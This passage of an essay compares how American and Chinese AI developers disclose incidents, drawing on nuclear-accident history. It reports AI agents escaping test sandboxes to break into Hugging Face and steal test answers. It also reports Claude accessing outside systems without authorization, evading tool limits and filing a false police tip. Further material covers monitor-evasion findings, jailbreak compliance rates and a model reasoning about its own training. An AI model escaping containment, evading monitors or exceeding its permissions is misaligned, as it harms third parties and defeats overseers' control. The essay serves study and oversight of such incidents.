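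Publicity might also make accidents more likely, because a crew that expects a dropped weapon to end up in the newspapers has a reason not to report it, and engineers then learn nothing from it. Sagan himself counted the fear of blame among the obstacles to learning. American aviation deals with this through a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which removes names from pilots' reports before sharing the lessons. In the 1991 *Flight Safety Digest*, Thomas Duke, a former airline captain, urged airline crews to use these reports far more and airlines to monitor flight recorders without punishing pilots for what the recordings showed.

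Secrecy did not make the American military services this candid. They withheld accident data from Carlson in 1959 even though his study was secret, so press coverage can hardly have been their main worry. They may have feared blame from other parts of the government, or simply not wanted outsiders looking into their affairs. Keeping accidents from the public did not speed the reports to the engineers who could have used them.

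## What American and Chinese AI developers disclose

The Pentagon's list of 32 nuclear accidents has gaps, but it is official and has a stated definition of an accident. Neither the American nor the Chinese government publishes a similar list for its AI developers. The public record of AI incidents consists mostly of news stories that researchers have collected in databases, plus reports by a few companies on what their own models did.

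### Counts from news stories

The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged this database with two others and counted 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. More than two-thirds came only from a monitor that groups news reports by event and is run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

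"Incident" has a much broader meaning in the AI databases than in the nuclear code words. In one case, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. In another, Google changed its search algorithms, and independent Turkish news sites lost 60 to 80 percent of their traffic. The databases also use different criteria for inclusion, so comparing their totals is like comparing a list of Broken Arrows with a list of Dull Swords.

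Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw count of AI incidents mixes disclosure, exposure and accident rate, much as a count of nuclear accidents does. Any of these could explain the rise from 233 to 362. Sean McGregor, one of the paper's authors, founded the AI Incident Database.

Their main example shows how much a single disclosure can change a count. They looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Because one entry can describe a single conversation or thousands, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose far more, from 2 to between 10,000 and 110,000. Most of that increase probably came from three entries that summarize a general problem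 instead of a single case, and one of these drew on figures OpenAI had published about its own users. A company that had never counted such users would have added nothing to the total.

The databases probably also miss more harms in China than in the United States. Mengesha and colleagues point out that databases built on news stories contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms. A Chinese chatbot that misleads its users in Chinese may cause as much harm as a recorded incident without appearing in them.

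Allmendinger and colleagues also examined what companies tell their investors. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, must describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable if they mislead. The researchers could compare company filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. In half of these cases, the company never mentioned that type of risk. The filings covered the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, which seldom cost the company anything.

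The companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. That figure may understate how much they disclosed, because the researchers looked for these reports in the filings and may not have counted posts on company websites. The sample is also biased toward large companies that write for investors in English, so it is poor evidence about Chinese developers whose shares don't trade in the United States.

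### How an incident becomes public

A missile that explodes in its silo announces itself, and everyone knows whose missile it was. AI incidents are often less obvious, and one can drop out of the record at any of these points:

- *Detection.* Someone has to notice that something went wrong. A model that fills in a form on a website leaves an entry that looks like any other.
- *Attribution.* Someone has to connect the event to an AI system, and the system to a company.
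- *Disclosure.* Someone who knows both things has to publish them.

A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, shows why attribution matters. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed on July 16, 2026, that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in a closed environment without internet access. The agents found an unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

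Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own, so the event would have been on record in any case. But without OpenAI's statement, the attack might have remained attributed to an unknown agent, and a serious incident would have been missing from OpenAI's own record.

### Anthropic's reports on its own models

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed incidents of its own several times in 2026. On July 30 it reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test.

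That search had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for an outside evaluator, the company found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, made a further case public. It reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

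On October 9 the company published a list of milder events, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorts them into four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool.

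Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local agencies. The company notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but did not name the organizations, partly at their request. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than in the earlier cases.

The best-known case was a form that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent to Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit forms in general. On July 18 the model reached a police page about an unsolved killing. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page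 contained no description.

The police never followed up the tip because it had gone to spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that nobody at the company knew about the tip until staff found it in the test logs on September 28. Detection took 72 days, and publication took another 11. Detection of the January case had taken about seven months.

The press concentrated on the police's anger. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, quoted the police in its headline on "real victims, grieving families". The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) presented this as criticism of the company for taking two months to report the incident. That wording suggests that the company knew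 for two months and kept quiet, but for most of that time it did not know. It is still fair to criticize the company for slow detection. Neither outlet mentioned the commands on a server in a headline, though they were arguably the more serious security matter.

A rival that had run the same test without searching its logs would have avoided such headlines. The police had not noticed anything wrong, and they had no way to trace a tip from a supposed witness to an AI company. The false tip resembles a warhead that a crew drops in a depot, because only the organization responsible can put either incident on record.

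The searches also suggest that the company's count of serious incidents is more reliable than its count of minor ones. The second search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first, although many were of kinds less likely to contain a break-in. The number of serious cases rose only from three to four, while a month later the company published a list of minor ones. Lists of Russian submarine events grew similarly, adding many incidents but few accidents. If the pattern holds for AI, a company's count of serious incidents should depend less on how hard it searches than its count of minor ones. However, the evidence comes from a single company, which designed the search, judged the severity and used Claude to review Claude's transcripts. The review could have missed kinds of misconduct that Claude does not recognize.

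### Safety tests of Chinese models

No Chinese developer is known to have published a comparable list of its own models' misconduct. The best figures on Chinese disclosure concern safety tests, which measure what a model might do, and not incidents. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report, summarizes the findings:

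| Disclosure | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 models presumably had some safety information, but the reviewers could not match any result to them. The companies may also have run tests without publishing the results, so the figures measure only what they published.

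Nobody seems to have counted American releases by the same method, and the result would depend heavily on which models were counted. The Chinese total averages 95 models per company, which must include many small or specialized versions. The leading American companies usually publish a system card, a long safety document, with a major new model. Counting all their releases since 2021, including minor versions, would give a lower share than counting only major models. The American share is very probably higher than 3.6 percent, but the size of the difference is unknown.

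The Chinese figure is also going out of date. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model. It included outside evaluations of the most serious risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. If more companies do this, the number of known problems in Chinese models will rise, even if the models get safer. Thorbecke also writes that developers published a safety report along with 3.6 percent of the models. The true share is lower, because most of the 31 results came out after launch.

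Chinese authorities know more about Chinese AI models than they publish. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, tests the models for safety and security. In July 2025 it released ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. But according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, most of its published results are anonymous, so readers usually can't tell which company made a risky model.

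In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the expanded benchmark, so it was unclear when results on the most serious risks would appear.

### What the safety index measures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave failing grades to one American, one Chinese and one European company. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade the leading developers using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

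| Company | Country | Overall grade | Grade for information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B+ | yes |
| OpenAI | US | C | B- | yes |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | B- | yes |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- | D | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D | no |
| xAI | US | F | D | no |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D- | no |
| Mistral | France | F | D- | no |

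The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest grades. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's grade, because it is one of the index's indicators and gives the panel evidence of good practices that an outsider could not see. A company with excellent private safeguards that published nothing would get a low grade.

Disclosing incidents therefore helps a company's grade in the index but makes its record look worse in an incident count. The reports Anthropic published from July to October lengthened its incident record, but they should help its grade for information sharing in the next edition. The current edition uses evidence only up to June 3, before any of them appeared. Someone could cite the index to show that Anthropic is the safest developer, or the incidents to show that it is the most accident-prone, but either measure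 would partly reflect how much the company publishes.

The grades show that a company's nationality is a poor guide to how much it discloses. The American company xAI ranked below two Chinese companies, and the European company Mistral came last, although Europe has some of the strictest AI rules. The Future of Life Institute considers Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers.

### Duties to report incidents

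California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most capable AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the authorities. The three laws define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI. Three of the definition's four categories require that harm has already occurred. The threshold ranges from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

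The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer. Arnold and Llerena applied its conditions to the attack on Hugging Face:

1. The model must use deception against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents broke out of their environment and used stolen answers, but the public accounts do not show whether they tried to hide it.
2. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The attack took place during a test, but that test was meant to measure hacking skills in a closed environment. The condition is arguably met.
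3. The event must demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is the hardest condition to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack. By the same reasoning, the events in Anthropic's October report almost certainly fell outside the definition too, so Anthropic could probably have legally kept them private. The Pentagon's definition of a nuclear accident is broader in that it covers events that injure nobody, such as an American crew dropping a bomb over the St. Lawrence River in 1950.

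Even legally required reports may not reach the public. Arnold and Llerena write that the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency services office is to publish only anonymous, combined information. Historians learned much of what they know about American nuclear accidents through FOIA requests, but an equivalent request in California would not reveal which developer had an incident. Under the European Union's AI Act, officials likewise receive reports of serious incidents but do not have to publish anything.

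Arnold and Llerena want the states to collect reports on a wider range of events, including surprising behavior that has not yet harmed anyone and incidents with unreleased models. They warn that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. One of their remedies is to let companies submit anonymous, pooled reports, much as NASA removes names from pilots' accounts. Such reports could spread safety lessons without punishing companies that look for problems, but outsiders could not use them to compare developers.

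Chinese reporting duties are older and serve a different purpose. According to the Future of Life Institute, rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to remove illegal content, adjust their models where necessary and report to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media such as deepfakes impose a similar duty. The institute notes that these rules are meant to control information and have no direct connection to catastrophic risks. That may be why Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no jurisdiction outside the European Union, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports.

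The Chinese system relies on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government" for the most advanced models, according to an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan quoted by ChinAI. There is some evidence that companies have prepared for this. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had an emergency plan for AI safety incidents, a round-the-clock duty roster and a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies. The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

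Chinese officials may therefore know of incidents that have never become public, as the Soviet leadership surely knew about its exploding missiles. American officials may also hold unpublished reports. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, through which foreign governments could learn of some cases (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The two countries differ most clearly in what their companies publish voluntarily, which can change much faster than the law.

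### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal some of what developers don't disclose if they are free to talk. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. This protection does not cover employees who go to a newspaper, so a similar rule would not have helped the officers who told Military Times about the mistaken B-52 flight in 2007.

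Contracts can also discourage people from speaking. In 2024, after the press exposed agreements that barred former OpenAI employees from criticizing the company, OpenAI released them from those agreements. The panel behind the Future of Life Institute's index found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but criticized the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Employees' concerns still reach the American press. Thorbecke mentions reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

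China seems to have no comparable law for AI employees. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations and major hazards, but this policy encourages people to inform the government, not the public. Telling anyone else can be risky. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning fellow doctors about a new disease. They withdrew the reprimand only after he had died of the disease.

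The index's reviewers found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, the most transparent of the Chinese companies they graded, and urged it to establish and publicize one. Russian submariners began to talk about their accidents only when they were no longer afraid to, and there has been no similar change for employees of Chinese AI companies. The lack of Chinese AI whistleblowers is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to report.

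## Comparing AI programs that disclose unequally

The methods that helped compare American and Soviet accidents are less useful for comparing AI developers, because figures on exposure are scarce and the counts of serious incidents are tiny. But outsiders can obtain and test many AI models, which they could never do with a Soviet warhead.

### Dividing incidents by exposure

Reactor-years worked well as a measure of exposure for submarines, but for AI the right measure depends on the harm. Bad advice from chatbots should be measured against the number of users, and break-ins by AI agents against the hours the agents work. For unreleased models, the right measure is how much the company uses them internally.

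Few of these figures are public. Companies announce user numbers when they choose to, but none of the leading developers seems to publish agent hours regularly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that AI leads 26 percent of its research and development and does none of it fully autonomously, according to Akinai (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six people from the evaluator METR employee-like access"). Because the total amount of work is unknown, this percentage can't be used to calculate an incident rate. For open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, even the developer doesn't know the exposure, because people run them on their own computers.

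Some of the best public figures come from Anthropic's searches for its own incidents, and they show that the results depend heavily on which measure of exposure is used.

| Serious cases | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 141,000 transcripts in the first search | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 | 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 4 | 481 million transcripts in the wider search | 1 in 120 million |

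These rates describe the same company and almost the same incidents, yet the highest is about 2,500 times the lowest. A developer that published only the lowest rate would look far safer than one that published only the highest. A narrow measure is more useful. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a test in nine of 43 runs, and testers could measure that rate for another company's model under the same conditions.

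### Incidents that nobody could hide

Comparing only the most visible events works less well for AI than for submarines, because people may notice an incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, without knowing whose model was responsible.

Most AI incidents that are both visible and easy to attribute involve things chatbots write in public. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X, where the company could not have concealed them. These cases allow a fair comparison of public chatbots, but they are poor evidence about models that break into computers or evade their developers' controls.

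The calculation of hidden accidents carries over more easily, but the result is less reassuring. To match the Soviet rate of naval reactor accidents, Western navies would have had to hide eight or nine of them, which is implausible. Anthropic found four serious cases in its own searches. Suppose that another developer has disclosed none and did the same amount of risky testing. It would match Anthropic's rate with four hidden incidents:

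**hidden incidents needed = 4 × (other developer's exposure ÷ Anthropic's exposure)**

If the other developer did only a quarter as much of this testing, one undisclosed incident would make the two equal, and two would reverse the ranking. It is plausible that one or two incidents are missing even if a company hides nothing, because it may not know about them. Anthropic did not notice one of its own cases for about seven months. Outsiders brought some of OpenAI's cases to light. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (August 2026) reported that two testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. A ranking of developers by their known serious incidents could therefore easily be overturned.

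### Comparing practices

The most informative part of the nuclear comparison was how each country handled its weapons. Historians could largely establish this without a full list of accidents. The corresponding questions for AI are whether dangerous tests are really cut off from the internet and whether anyone monitors models during training. The first matters because the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models began in tests that should have been cut off.

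The best evidence on monitoring comes from *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that when their work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. An incident count would have missed this gap, because a company cannot count incidents it isn't monitoring for. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to these runs for its most capable models.

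Comparing practices still depends on disclosure, because outsiders usually have to take a developer's word for what its practices are. Z.ai's emergency plan and duty roster, for example, are known from its own answers to a survey. An organization can also break its own written rules, as the Russian Navy did with the *Yekaterinburg*. Outsiders can see a few practices, though. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for about two weeks after launch because of cybersecurity risks.

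### What outsiders can test

Researchers can run the same tests on every open-weight model and publish the results without the developer's permission. By contrast, foreign engineers could not take a Soviet warhead into a laboratory to test whether it would survive a fire. The best open-weight models are Chinese, while the most capable American models are closed. So although Chinese developers publish less about safety than American developers do, they have made more of their best models available for inspection.

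Independent tests also avoid a weakness of developers' own results: each company sets up its tests differently. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the company removed some benchmarks' automatic checks against cheating because the checks rejected valid work, and had an AI model inspect the solutions instead. That may have been sensible, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those of a rival that kept the original checks. Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

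Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether models work against their developers, tested GLM-5.3 and published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* in October 2026. The model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

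This finding required reading the model's reasoning, which anyone who runs an open-weight model can do, so it did not depend on Z.ai's candor. But outsiders need OpenAI's permission to read its models' raw reasoning. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, lists that reasoning among the things the lab had to negotiate to see.

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the model R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Historians have no comparable result for nuclear weapons, because nobody put American and Soviet weapons through the same test. The agency belongs to one of the two competing governments, but researchers elsewhere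 can download the DeepSeek model and check the result. The models are now old, however, and the test measured resistance to misuse, not how many incidents DeepSeek has had.

Testing a bomb's design would not have revealed how often crews dropped the bombs, and testing a finished AI model has a similar limit. Z.ai has not disclosed what data it used to train GLM-5.3, and the model's weights do not show this or whether an earlier version escaped from a test environment. An army could also retrain a public model for its own purposes and keep the result secret. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It listed models' awareness that they are being tested as another weakness of such tests.

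The most advanced American models are closed to outsiders during the same period. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so no independent researcher could have downloaded it and found the danger beforehand. To learn what happens inside a company, the public in both countries depends on the developer, leaks, or outsiders the developer lets in.

### Evaluators inside American companies

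On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions.

Akinai sets out terms under which six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They do not see customer data or legally privileged information, and they see details of the models' architecture only with special approval. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require the team to remove information in certain categories, and it makes the final decision about what belongs in them. METR may state publicly how much access it actually had.

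OpenAI followed a month later, on November 16, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR's first task is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The table compares three of the arrangements.

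| Company and evaluator | Scope | What the company may keep out of public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with broad access to internal tools and systems | Information in set categories, as Anthropic interprets them |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models subvert human control | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
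| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, studying OpenAI's own alignment tests | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will see the parts withheld from the public. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models applies to the models that outsiders cannot test themselves.

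Apollo's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also bar it from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A historian of Soviet accidents working under this rule would have had little to publish, because so much of the record is unconfirmed testimony.

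In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who pointed out that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. Even then, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone not on an approved list. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships over time and that assessors could ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, since nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but thought they did not fulfill Altman's promise.

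METR's work at Anthropic shows what such access can add, even at a comparatively open developer. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined an internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review under the older terms that applied, but it removed nothing. The internal version contained examples of worrying behavior and of how the monitoring had responded. According to Akinai, these examples led the reviewers to conclude that the monitoring was weaker, and some risks of sabotage higher, than the public version suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had left out.

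In the next case, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had described three weeks earlier. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including an unwelcome one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. At least one independent group had seen the evidence that Anthropic removed, whereas readers of a redacted Sandia report have to guess at the missing parts.

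Embedded evaluators probably raise the chance that a serious incident becomes public, because they can look at training and internal use and have no product to protect. How much depends on the company's continued consent. In the earlier exercise covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participating company could have withdrawn partway through. None of these arrangements involves a Chinese developer, so they may at first lengthen the American incident record.

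### The 1971 agreement and the 2026 channel

Governments can also tell each other about accidents without telling the public. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do so on September 30, 1971, in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually called the Accident Measures Agreement. It obliges each side to notify the other:

- immediately, of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war
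- immediately, if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk
- in advance, of planned missile launches that will go beyond its territory in the other side's direction

These duties are narrow, and the duty to report accidents covers only what American code words call a Nucflash, an accident that could create a risk of war, not an ordinary Broken Arrow. The Soviet government could reasonably have decided that the explosion at Vilyuchinsk created no such risk, and the United States could have said the same about Damascus. Both governments could therefore comply with the agreement while keeping almost complete secrecy about the accidents historians would like to count.

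Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents when they met in Washington in September 2026, as Lee describes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI, short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI, and the Chinese version refers to AI incidents. Neither published version defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or obliges either state to report any particular event. The 1971 agreement at least specifies which events a state must report and when.

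There is no public sign that either government has used the channel, though they could have exchanged a warning privately. On November 10, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still spoke of an agreement to establish it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

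The Soviet and American governments that made the 1971 agreement owned the weapons and controlled the people who handled them. Most advanced AI models belong to companies, so even through a well-designed channel, a government could only pass on what it learns from those companies. American reporting laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. An alert would also inform another government, not the public, and governments can keep such knowledge in their files for a long time, as the CIA did with Kyshtym.

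### What a short record is worth

A clean record from a secretive developer is evidence of safety, but only weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is equally likely to be a safer one, with an expected four serious incidents over some period, or a more dangerous one, with an expected twenty. None has become public. If incidents occur independently of one another, the chances are as follows:

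| Disclosure probability | Chance of a clean record if safer | Chance of a clean record if more dangerous | Resulting chance that the developer is the safer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | less than 1 in 10 million | almost 100% |
| 5% | 82% | 37% | 69% |

A clean record is almost conclusive evidence that the open developer is safe, but it raises the chance that the closed developer is safe from 50 percent to only 69 percent.

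A clean record is not evidence of danger either, because whatever the probability of disclosure, an empty list is at least as likely from the safer developer as from the more dangerous one. Secrecy itself might be evidence of danger if secretive organizations have more to hide or, as Sagan argued, learn less from their mistakes, but those claims need their own evidence. Companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons, and under Chinese rules, reports go to the government instead of the public. The Soviet Union was secretive, yet its practice with its bombers was safer than the American one.

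People who want to restrict Chinese models cannot treat the lack of reported incidents as a sign of a cover-up, nor can opponents of American reporting rules treat it as proof that developers are just as safe without them. A hospital or ministry can still require the missing evidence, such as test results and outside inspection, before it uses a model. It can do so without assuming that the model is dangerous, and it could require the same of an American company.

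### When candor looks like carelessness

Developers know that people compare their records. If customers, journalists and officials read a long list of incidents as a sign of carelessness, a company can improve its reputation by publishing less. It can also define incidents narrowly or stop searching its logs for them. Not searching is the most harmful choice, because the company's own engineers don't learn of the problems either.

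So far the two leading American companies have not visibly become less open. Anthropic announced METR's access six days after it published its list of unintended actions, and Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public. Bad publicity seems to have pushed both companies toward more outside scrutiny. But this is weak evidence, because it covers only two companies over a few months, and both want a reputation for taking safety seriously. A developer that responded to bad publicity by closing its logs would leave no public sign of it.

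The penalty for candor would shrink if people judged companies by how quickly they detect and correct incidents, and credited them for disclosing ones that no outsider would have found. It would shrink further if every developer had to let evaluators in. Anthropic already lets evaluators in and has called on all frontier AI companies to do the same, which would also benefit Anthropic. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.
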